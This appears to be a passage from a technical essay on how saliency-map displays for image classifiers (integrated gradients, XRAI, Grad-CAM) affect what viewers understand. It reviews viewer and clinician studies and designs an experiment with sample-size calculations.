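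The result can depend heavily on which operation comes first. In a positive-only map of the checkerboard model, half the pixels are bright. Closing turns the map into a solid bright patch, while opening turns it black, and neither picture shows the pattern the model uses. Opening with this window also erases any bright line less than 3 pixels wide, however strong its scores are.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case cleaning up the map misrepresents the model. They suggest making the clean-up a separate setting, so users can turn it off without changing the rest of the display.

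### Outlines and overlays

Viewers also need to match the map to the photograph. Placing the two side by side makes this difficult, while laying the map on top hides part of the photograph. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues lay the map over a greyscale copy of the photograph so that the colours don't clash, and suggest letting users click to switch to the original photograph.

They also draw outlines, which leave most of the photograph uncovered:

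1. Clip and clean up the map, then mark every pixel that still has a non-zero score.
2. Group marked pixels that touch each other into patches.
3. Rank the patches by the sum of their scores and keep the highest-ranked ones.
4. Draw only the border of each remaining patch.

The lower clipping threshold strongly affects the outlines because nearly every pixel has a non-zero score before clipping. If pixels were marked at random and only those sharing a side counted as touching, marking 30% of the image would produce many small patches. Marking more than about 59% would merge most of the marked pixels into one patch spanning the image.

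Ranking patches by their sum favours large ones. A patch of 1,000 pixels with an average score of 0.001 totals 1.0 and would rank above a 20-pixel lesion with an average of 0.03, which totals 0.6. XRAI ranks by the average, which would put the lesion first if it had its own segment. Google Cloud's outlines for IG are not ranked, and its *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that they may extend across objects.

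An outline also hides how the scores vary inside it. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) calls binary masks, which mark each pixel as in or out, the least detailed display and heat maps the most detailed. Contour lines at several levels are a compromise, since they show some of the variation without covering the photograph.

### Whole regions

A region display loses detail within each segment. For XRAI, Google Cloud recommends starting without clipping and uses a colour scale from blue for the least influential regions to yellow for the most influential. These labels can mislead because XRAI ranks evidence against the class last, so the dog in the map for "cat" could appear blue even if it strongly lowers the "cat" score.

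The other common display shows only the highest-ranked part of the image. The tuberculosis study *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, for example, shows only XRAI regions at or above the 70th percentile. This has the same weakness as percentile clipping. If all the evidence for a class lies in 2% of the image, nine tenths of the area shown in a top-20% display contains no evidence for that class.

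### What ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues tested clipping and outlines with five board-certified ophthalmologists, using retina photographs and IG scores from a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of the doctors judged each image. Each doctor first graded the disease from the photograph alone, then saw two displays of the same scores side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. They could also give reasons, such as a display missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

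The first comparison set unclipped maps against clipped ones on 87 images. The clipping was harsher than in the fireboat example, capping scores at the 95th percentile and setting those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the unclipped maps by about two to one. Unclipped maps missed important features more often, which explained most of the cases where a doctor preferred the clipped version. Clipped maps more often highlighted features the doctors considered irrelevant. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues conclude that they had probably clipped too aggressively, and suggest giving users a slider.

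No single setting suits every image. In one image of a severely diseased retina, for example, the unclipped map left out many small haemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels). Both doctors who judged this image preferred the clipped map.

The second comparison set clipped maps against outlines on 51 images. The doctors preferred outlines by about two to one, even though the outlines missed features more often. Missed features were a reason in 31 of the 36 trials in which a doctor didn't prefer the outlines. The clean-up step may have erased small features before the software drew the borders.

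The study didn't compare outlines directly with unclipped maps because the doctors were short of time. Both beat the clipped maps by a similar margin, so the results don't show which the doctors would have preferred.

The two comparisons produced 174 and 102 judgements. If these were independent, as the paper assumes, a two-thirds preference would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in the first comparison and 9 in the second. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same five people made all the judgements.

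The study measured which displays the doctors preferred, not whether the displays improved diagnosis. The doctors judged relevance by their own medical knowledge, but as Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues point out, a feature that looks irrelevant to a doctor may reveal a flaw in the model or a real sign of disease that people haven't learned to use. So a display can lose votes because it accurately shows what the model relies on.

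Kapishnikov and colleagues cite this work in the XRAI paper for the claim that people find regions easier to understand than pixels, but it offers limited support. The outlines enclosed connected patches, so the second comparison suggests that doctors like clearly marked shapes. But the patches came from the scores, not from colour segments, and doctors had already liked the competing pixel map less than the plain version. Nobody tested how well the doctors understood either display.

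The XRAI paper also cites the work of Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues for the claim that clutter increases mental effort. They didn't measure this in their experiments either, but argued for it by contrasting a crowded scatter plot with a bar chart.

### Choosing a display for the purpose

A person looking for a small lesion needs precision. XRAI's widening step can dilute a small mark's score, and opening can erase the mark from a pixel map. A mildly clipped pixel map without clean-up is a better starting point, preferably with a way to see the original image. Such a map can still be hard to read. *Case Study* (2017) found that IG's highlights on retina images were so scattered that vital lesions were hard to tell from minor features. Lesions were easier to see when the researchers attributed the output to the units of an intermediate convolutional layer and kept only the most influential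 ones.

Tests on small lesions can favour scattered maps. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compared IG with Grad-CAM on retina images, keeping the top 3% of pixels for IG and the top 10% for Grad-CAM. It counted any overlap with a lesion as a hit. If IG's pixels were scattered at random, at least one would land in a 50-pixel lesion 78% of the time. A single round blob covering 10% of a 224 by 224 image, placed at random, would touch the lesion about 12% of the time. More hits for IG would therefore be weak evidence that its map singles out lesions.

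Debugging requires a display that shows unexpected evidence. In the retina example from Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, the clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the photograph, which is not a sign of disease. They suggest that some camera makes may have produced more images of certain disease stages, so that the network learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor using the map for diagnosis would reasonably call this highlight irrelevant, but a developer needs to see it. The developer could then fill in the notch and measure how the output changes.

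For debugging, it makes sense to show attributions of both signs, try several clipping levels and leave out the clean-up. If the model may rely on a texture, the pixel map is worth keeping even if it looks noisy, because a region map can average the texture's positive and negative scores to zero. A region map can still help locate a larger mark, such as a logo, if the segmentation separates the mark from its surroundings.

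A lay person who wants to know why a model labelled a photograph "dog" usually doesn't need pixel detail. A few regions over a greyscale photograph are easier to read, and Google Cloud recommends XRAI for this kind of high-level summary. The caption should name the class and explain that the borders come from the image's colours. Otherwise, viewers may take a neat outline of the dog to mean that the model used the whole animal. They would learn more from a report of how much the output falls when the marked area is blurred than from a smoother picture.

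Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues warn against tidying a map until it matches what people expect. People may ignore a cluttered map, but one that selectively highlights the features they consider important encourages confirmation bias and hides the cases in which the model reaches its prediction differently than a person would.

*Active and Inactive Tuberculosis Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks with MLP-Mixer* multiplies Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays by a lung mask to remove everything outside the lungs, then filters out weak values. The maps look medically sensible because the mask prevents them from showing anything else. If the network relied on a label or a tube outside the lungs, viewers could not tell from these maps. Showing the unmasked map first would avoid this problem.

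### Google Cloud's guidance on IG and XRAI

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends IG for low-contrast images such as X-rays and XRAI for natural scenes with several objects. The company's page on limitations gives the reasons. IG highlights important areas "regardless of contrast", but its fine detail makes it hard to compare the importance of different areas. XRAI produces a smoother, more readable map, but Google Cloud says it works poorly on low-contrast images of a single shade, very tall or wide images, and very large images.

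The claim about IG is only partly right. IG doesn't need a visible border around an object, because it doesn't segment the image. But a black baseline suppresses dark areas of an X-ray, as it did the centre of the black beetle. Google Cloud suggests that using both a black and a white baseline can improve the results.

The warning about XRAI is plausible, because its segmentation can miss low-contrast features. But Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, found that XRAI located disease on chest X-rays better than the seven other methods they tested. They compared the maps with expert outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and with boxes around signs of pneumonia. The table shows the area under the ROC curve. The average mask combines other patients' outlines or boxes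 and is the same for every image.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| IG | 0.669 | 0.787 |
| Average mask | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.874 | 0.947 |

XRAI clearly outperformed IG on both tasks, although IG used only 25 steps, so calculation error may have contributed to the gap. For pneumonia, XRAI beat the average mask, which ignores the patient's image, by only 0.004. The lead was larger on the precision-recall measure that Arun and colleagues prefer for small targets, at 0.519 against 0.465.

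Arun and colleagues also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. XRAI's similarity was 0.81 for pneumothorax and 0.72 for pneumonia. XRAI maps of two different X-rays from the trained network had average similarities of 0.63 and 0.65. Randomizing the weights therefore changed the XRAI map less than switching to another patient's X-ray did. IG also failed this test, but by a smaller margin. Its similarity was 0.31 after randomization and 0.24 between different X-rays for pneumothorax, and 0.23 and 0.21 for pneumonia.

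Kapishnikov and colleagues had argued that XRAI must depend on the model because IG does. The randomisation result doesn't disprove this. XRAI's segments come from the image, so they stay the same when the weights change. Two maps with the same borders can look alike even if they rank the regions differently. XRAI also located both diseases better with trained weights than with random ones. For pneumonia, IG showed no significant difference between trained and random weights, although Google Cloud recommends IG for X-rays.

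Other medical work also casts doubt on a blanket rule against XRAI. *Visual Interpretable and Explainable Deep Learning Models for Brain Tumor MRI* (2022) reports that XRAI gave the best maps on brain scans and also produced segmented regions on chest X-rays. For one network, though, only 35% of XRAI's maps highlighted features close to an expert's segmentation, and this comparison tests just plausibility.

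Google Cloud bases its advice about very large images on running time, which is a sound reason because XRAI took about 30 seconds on images of only 224 by 224 pixels in Hartley and colleagues' test. Google Cloud gives no reason for excluding panoramas. For X-rays, computing both maps and testing the areas where they disagree seems better than ruling out XRAI in advance. If the aim is to find the disease rather than explain the classifier, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to find the disease.

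## Testing whether viewers read the map correctly

Between them, viewer studies of saliency maps measure at least four things: which display people prefer, whether they can tell what a map marks, whether they can predict the model's output after seeing it, and whether they make better decisions with the model's help. Doing well on one measure doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Viewers may like a neat outline around a whole cat and find it easy to read, yet form the wrong expectation if the model recognises the cat by its ear tips alone.

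### Preference

Preference is the easiest to measure and gives the least information about the model. The ophthalmologists' choices between clipped maps and outlines measured preference. For region maps, the closest evidence comes from *Beyond Pixels*, in which Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) tested segmenters. They kept the attribution method fixed (LIME) and changed only the algorithm that divides the image into regions. They recruited 87 people through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk to rate explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5.

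The last two columns of the table come from separate automatic tests on 100 images. They show how often the prediction stayed the same when only the marked segments remained, and how often it changed when those segments were removed.

| Segmenter | Mean rating | Times rated best | Prediction kept | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 4.16 | 1,042 | 77 | 72 |
| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 253 | 71 | 43 |
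| SLIC | 3.01 | 150 | 74 | 39 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 205 | 79 | 44 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 90 | 68 | 33 |

Viewers clearly preferred SAM's segments to those of Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which XRAI uses. But their ratings matched the automatic tests only loosely. Watershed's segments preserved the prediction most often, but viewers gave them the second-lowest rating. SAM's large lead in the removal test may be partly due to its explanations covering more of the image (0.17 against 0.12 for Felzenszwalb on the paper's compactness measure).

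Participants rated the explanations based on their own intuitive understanding and the predicted class. A segment that cleanly outlines an acoustic guitar fits the label "acoustic guitar" whether or not the model used the whole instrument. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how a model works. Replacing XRAI's segmenter with SAM would probably make its maps more popular, but a preference study couldn't show whether they were more accurate.

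### Judging what a map marks

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger tested how the display affects whether people think a map fits an object. They divided 90 participants equally between binary masks, contour lines and heat maps. For each of 60 images, each participant saw the same Grad-CAM map under nine display settings, next to the photograph with the object outlined, and selected every version they thought captured the object well.

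The researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps. Some marked far too much, covering at least three quarters of the object but with at most a quarter of the marked area on it. Others marked a small part of the object and little else. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little.

This tolerance was greatest for contours and heat maps, where participants accepted 4.24 and 3.90 versions of the oversized maps, compared with 2.63 for masks. A mask marks every pixel in a region equally, whereas viewers can discount the dimmer parts of a heat map. Acceptance also rose more with better overlap for contours and heat maps. An increase of 0.1 in intersection over union was associated with about 0.85 more accepted versions for contours and 0.80 for heat maps, but only 0.44 for masks. However, participants reported that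 contours took more mental effort than heat maps.

Viewers were also more likely to accept maps with nearly two-valued scores. Zhao and colleagues measured this property with entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few levels. Entropy's effect on the number of accepted versions was clearest for maps that covered too much, and the average effect across all maps was uncertain (−0.48, with a margin of 0.80). In a second analysis, of individual choices, the effect was clear for both masks and contours.

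Two of these tendencies probably favour XRAI. Viewers tend to forgive a map that covers too much, and XRAI's widened segments often extend beyond the evidence. A display of XRAI's top 20% is also exactly two-valued. In the black cat example, viewers would probably accept an XRAI map of the whole animal more readily than a correct pixel map that covers only the ear tips.

The entropy result is harder to apply to grain. If the entropy depends only on how many pixels have each score, shuffling the pixels turns a smooth blob into grain without changing the entropy. An IG map with a few strong scores and a great many near zero could even have low entropy. Grad-CAM maps contain no grain, so the experiment didn't test whether grain makes a map harder to read.

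Also, participants judged how well the maps fit the outlined object rather than the model. Each map could explain any of the model's five highest-ranked classes, so a participant could accept a map as a good match for a beagle when it explained a different class. In the paper's own example, a viewer sees a map covering a beagle and assumes that the model predicted "beagle", when it predicted "grass".

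#### Recognising what is left

Another way to test a map is to hide everything outside the marked area and ask people what they see. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023) did this with segments chosen by XRAI, by Grad-CAM and by people. The human segments came from eye-movement recordings or manual selection, and participants classified both kinds quickly and accurately. XRAI's segments consistently slowed them down and caused more errors. Grad-CAM's segments had this effect only for objects, and those for indoor scenes and landscapes were as easy to classify as the human ones.

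The paper suggests that earlier tests could have missed XRAI's difficulties because they used ImageNet, whose photographs usually centre on one object. It also acknowledges that participants in its own task could sometimes find the answer by ruling out other categories instead of recognising the segment.

These results count against the assumption that region maps are easy to understand because they consist of connected patches. XRAI may still have picked the right patches, since a patch that puzzles people may be what the network uses, as with the sparse images that Carter and colleagues' networks classified easily.

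#### Naming the parts

More recent work tries to show viewers what a marked region represents as well as where it is. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) splits an explanation into concepts such as "yellow beak" and produces a map for each one. In its viewer test, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five candidates for the same class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

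Participants chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD. All three methods explain a model through concepts, and each participant judged all three, so the gaps in accuracy don't come from differences between groups of viewers. However, the candidates participants chose from came from the method under test, so a low score may mean that the method's concepts resemble each other rather than that its highlighting is hard to see.

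Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with IG in automatic insertion and deletion tests, but they did not show viewers IG maps or any other ordinary saliency maps. The experiment with viewers therefore supports labelled parts over other kinds of concepts, but it does not show whether viewers would understand a ConEx map better than a region map. Matching a concept is also a different task from predicting what the model will do.

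### Predicting the model's output

If people understand how a model works, they should be able to predict its output for new images. The experimenter can check these predictions by running the model. This test also penalises maps that are easy to read but wrong.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar examples, including some the network had got wrong. Half the participants saw saliency maps beside the examples. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards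 through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

Participants with maps predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one correct answer in 14. Maps had no effect on confidence.

Averaged over all groups, people's predictions were accurate 79.4% of the time when the network correctly detected the animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one. People seem to have predicted that the network would report what they saw themselves. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

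The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times by mistake. Someone who always answered that the network would detect the animal would have scored 71%, more than the 60.7% averaged by participants with maps. Their score therefore isn't evidence that they understood the network well, but the comparison between the two groups is still fair because both saw the same photographs.

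The maps did change which features participants listed as ones they thought the network was sensitive to. Features that a map could mark, such as ears, legs or fur, made up 83.9% of those listed by participants with maps and 54.6% of those listed by participants without. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that the maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which affect the whole image and have no location to highlight.

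#### A comparison that includes IG

The largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested IG itself in experiments with 1,150 participants across three scenarios. In the first, a classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. The second used leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. Participants studied images with the model's answers and one type of map, then predicted its answers for new images without a map, so that they could not read the answer off it.

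Each condition had 30 participants. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw a map of visually striking areas computed without the model. The utility score is a group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, so a score of 1 means the maps gave no benefit.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
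| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

IG helped in the first two scenarios. In the husky experiment, accuracy in the final session was 73.2% with IG and 62.9% without maps. Grad-CAM's coarse maps worked even better, at 84.1%, plausibly because the clue was the whole snowy background, which a blob marks more directly than scattered pixels do. For the leaves, where the useful evidence is presumably finer, the coarse map had no advantage. None of the maps helped people understand the model's errors on ImageNet.

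The comparison between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad comes closest to isolating noise, because the second map is a smoothed version of the first. With SmoothGrad, utility rose from 1.06 to 1.20 for huskies and wolves, stayed the same for leaves, and fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for the ImageNet errors. With 30 people per group, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The pattern still suggests that how much a cleaner map helps depends on the kind of evidence the viewer needs to find. SmoothGrad also changes the attribution scores, so legibility alone may not explain the gain on huskies and wolves.

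Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures predicted whether a map would help people. Measures of how complex a map looks, or of how hard it is to tell which feature it marks, predicted failures better. Ranking methods on insertion, deletion or information curves therefore cannot replace testing whether viewers read the maps correctly.

#### What one map leaves out

People may also fail to predict a model's output because a single map lacks the information they need. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided 60 engineering students into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs with an explanation and predicted, for each photograph, which of two partly hidden versions the network would classify more confidently.

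Students with Grad-CAM averaged 5.3 correct answers and those with I-GOS averaged 5.4, close to the five expected from random guessing. I-GOS uses integrated gradients to find a decisive mask. The third group averaged 8.6 with a structured attention graph, which shows several small regions that are each enough for a confident prediction, and how far the confidence falls when a patch is missing from one of them.

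The task suits the graph because both use partly hidden images. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the matching parts of the graph. Another group without this feature scored significantly lower, though still higher than the groups with single maps. Even so, the graph's advantage suggests a limit of single maps. In the capped model of an object and the sky, even a cleaned-up map with one score per pixel can't show that the object is enough by itself and that the sky matters only if the object is hidden.

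Students were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers with Grad-CAM and I-GOS, but with the graph they were less confident when they were wrong. This matters because someone who knows they haven't understood the model can check it in another way.

### Decisions made with the model's help

Decision studies come closest to actual use, but the map's contribution is hard to isolate because the person usually sees the model's answer too. A good answer helps even if the map is useless.

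Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested IG maps with ten ophthalmologists, who graded diabetic eye disease on 1,796 retina images from 1,612 patients. The doctors worked without help, with the model's grades, or with the grades and an IG heat map. According to the trade publication Ophthalmology 360, they detected 79% of moderate or worse cases without help, 88% with the grades and 89% with both. They correctly cleared a high share of patients without such disease in all three conditions.

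In these figures, the grades account for nine of the ten percentage points gained. Comparing the two assisted conditions, grades alone and grades with the map, isolates the map's effect, and Ophthalmology 360 describes them as equally effective in most cases. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presents the study as evidence that explanations can increase doctors' accuracy and confidence, which is true of the grades and map together compared with no help.

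The map may also have done harm. The same summary reports that adding it improved accuracy for patients with the disease but reduced it for those without. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* also reports lower accuracy for healthy patients but attributes it to the model's assistance in general, so it is less certain that the map was responsible.

An IG map could plausibly mislead doctors about a healthy eye if the software scales each map's brightness to its own maximum. Even a retina with no lesions can then produce bright specks, which a doctor may take for early signs of disease. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but one could do so by fixing the brightness scale across patients, so that a map with only weak scores looks dark.

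Doctors initially took longer to grade with assistance but then became faster, and their grading time fell most when they had both the grades and the map. A short experiment could therefore make a map seem more burdensome than it would be after some practice.

### An experiment that would isolate noise

No published experiment appears to compare XRAI with pixel-level IG on the same viewers. The XRAI paper contains no viewer study; Kapishnikov and colleagues relied on information curves, object outlines and their own visual inspection. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), shows the top 5% of a lighthouse photograph according to Grad-CAM, XRAI and IG, but only as an example.

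The studies above also don't separate grain from other differences between maps. Grad-CAM and IG differ in how they compute scores as well as in how smooth they look. A cleaner experiment would use one model, one set of photographs and one set of IG scores, and would vary only what happens to the scores afterwards. It needs five groups of viewers:

- no map
- the IG pixel map
- the same map after blurring
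- an XRAI region map made from the same scores
- a deliberately wrong region map, with the same segments but their scores reassigned at random.

The wrong map serves as a control because it looks as tidy as the correct one. If it helps viewers just as much, the correct map's benefit can't come from information about the model. All the maps should use the same colours and highlight the same share of the image, since viewers respond to colour and to the size of the highlighted area.

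The experiment could then run as follows.

1. Select a few hundred photographs, including some that the model misclassifies and some in which it relies on the background.
2. Make two altered versions of each photograph by blurring two different areas of equal size. Place these areas without consulting any of the maps.
3. Run the model on both versions and keep the pairs whose class scores differ clearly.
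4. Assign each viewer to one group at random and explain how to read that group's map.
5. Show the original photograph with its map, and ask the viewer to point to the area it marks most strongly.
6. Show the two altered versions and ask which one the model will score higher for the named class. Record the answer, the time taken and the viewer's confidence.

Step 5 tests whether people can read the map, and step 6 tests whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour. If someone points to the right area but makes the wrong prediction, that would suggest the map is readable but uninformative. The blurred areas should be plain circles or squares, because blurring areas that follow XRAI's segments would favour the region map.

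The group without maps is necessary because people can often guess the answer from the photograph. Most would expect blurring a dog's face to impair a dog classifier more than blurring a patch of lawn. The pairs should include enough cases where the obvious answer is wrong to keep such guesses from dominating.

| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The blurred map beats the pixel map | Grain made the pixel map harder to use, or its single-pixel scores were misleading |
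| The region map beats the blurred map | Segment borders help viewers beyond the effect of smoothing |
| The pixel map beats both | Viewers used fine detail that the other maps lost |
| Both region maps do equally well | Viewers gained nothing from the ranking of the regions |
| The wrong map does worse than no map | Viewers follow a tidy map even when it is false |

The first result is ambiguous because blurring changes the information in the map as well as its appearance. An additional condition could resolve this by adding artificial speckle to the region map. Within each segment, the software would raise the scores of a randomly chosen half of the pixels and lower the rest by the same amount. A segment with an average score of 0.002 might then contain scores of 0.012 and −0.008, with the same average. The two maps would have the same average score in every region and differ only in speckle,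 so a drop in accuracy would have to come from the speckled map being harder to read.

### How many judgements it takes

Suppose 60% of predictions are correct with the pixel map and the experiment should be able to detect an increase to 70%. A common standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent judgements needed per group is

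$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With 0.6 and 0.7, this is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 judgements per group.

Smaller differences require far more judgements. By the same formula, detecting the increase that Alqaraawi and colleagues found, from 55.1% to 60.7%, would require about 1,200 judgements per group. They had 448, from 32 people who judged 14 photographs each, so their result is worth replicating.

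The formula assumes that judgements are independent, as they would be if each viewer judged only one image. Judgements by the same person tend to be correlated, because some people are better at the task than others. If each viewer judges $m$ images and any two of their judgements have correlation $\rho$, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The table uses $\rho = 0.05$.

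| Images per viewer | Judgements per group | Viewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 10 | 512 | 52 |
| 20 | 688 | 35 |
| 40 | 1,041 | 27 |

Twenty images per viewer is a reasonable compromise. Forty would reduce each group by only eight viewers and would tire everyone. Five groups of 35 make 175 people, well within the range of existing studies. If the correlation were 0.1, each group would need 52 viewers.

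A pilot study should estimate the correlation, since it depends on the task. The correlation was probably small in the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues. Individual accuracies had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, while chance alone would produce about 13 with 14 equally difficult questions.

Testing several differences also raises the number of judgements needed. With three planned comparisons (pixel against blurred, blurred against region, and correct against wrong region map), dividing the 5% significance level by three keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less. Each group then needs about 470 independent judgements, or 46 viewers judging 20 images each if judgements by the same viewer have a correlation of 0.05.

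Photographs also vary in difficulty, and adding viewers doesn't correct for that. If everyone judged the same 20 photographs, a clear result might hold only for those 20. Each viewer should instead judge a random selection from the full set, with every photograph appearing equally often in all five groups.
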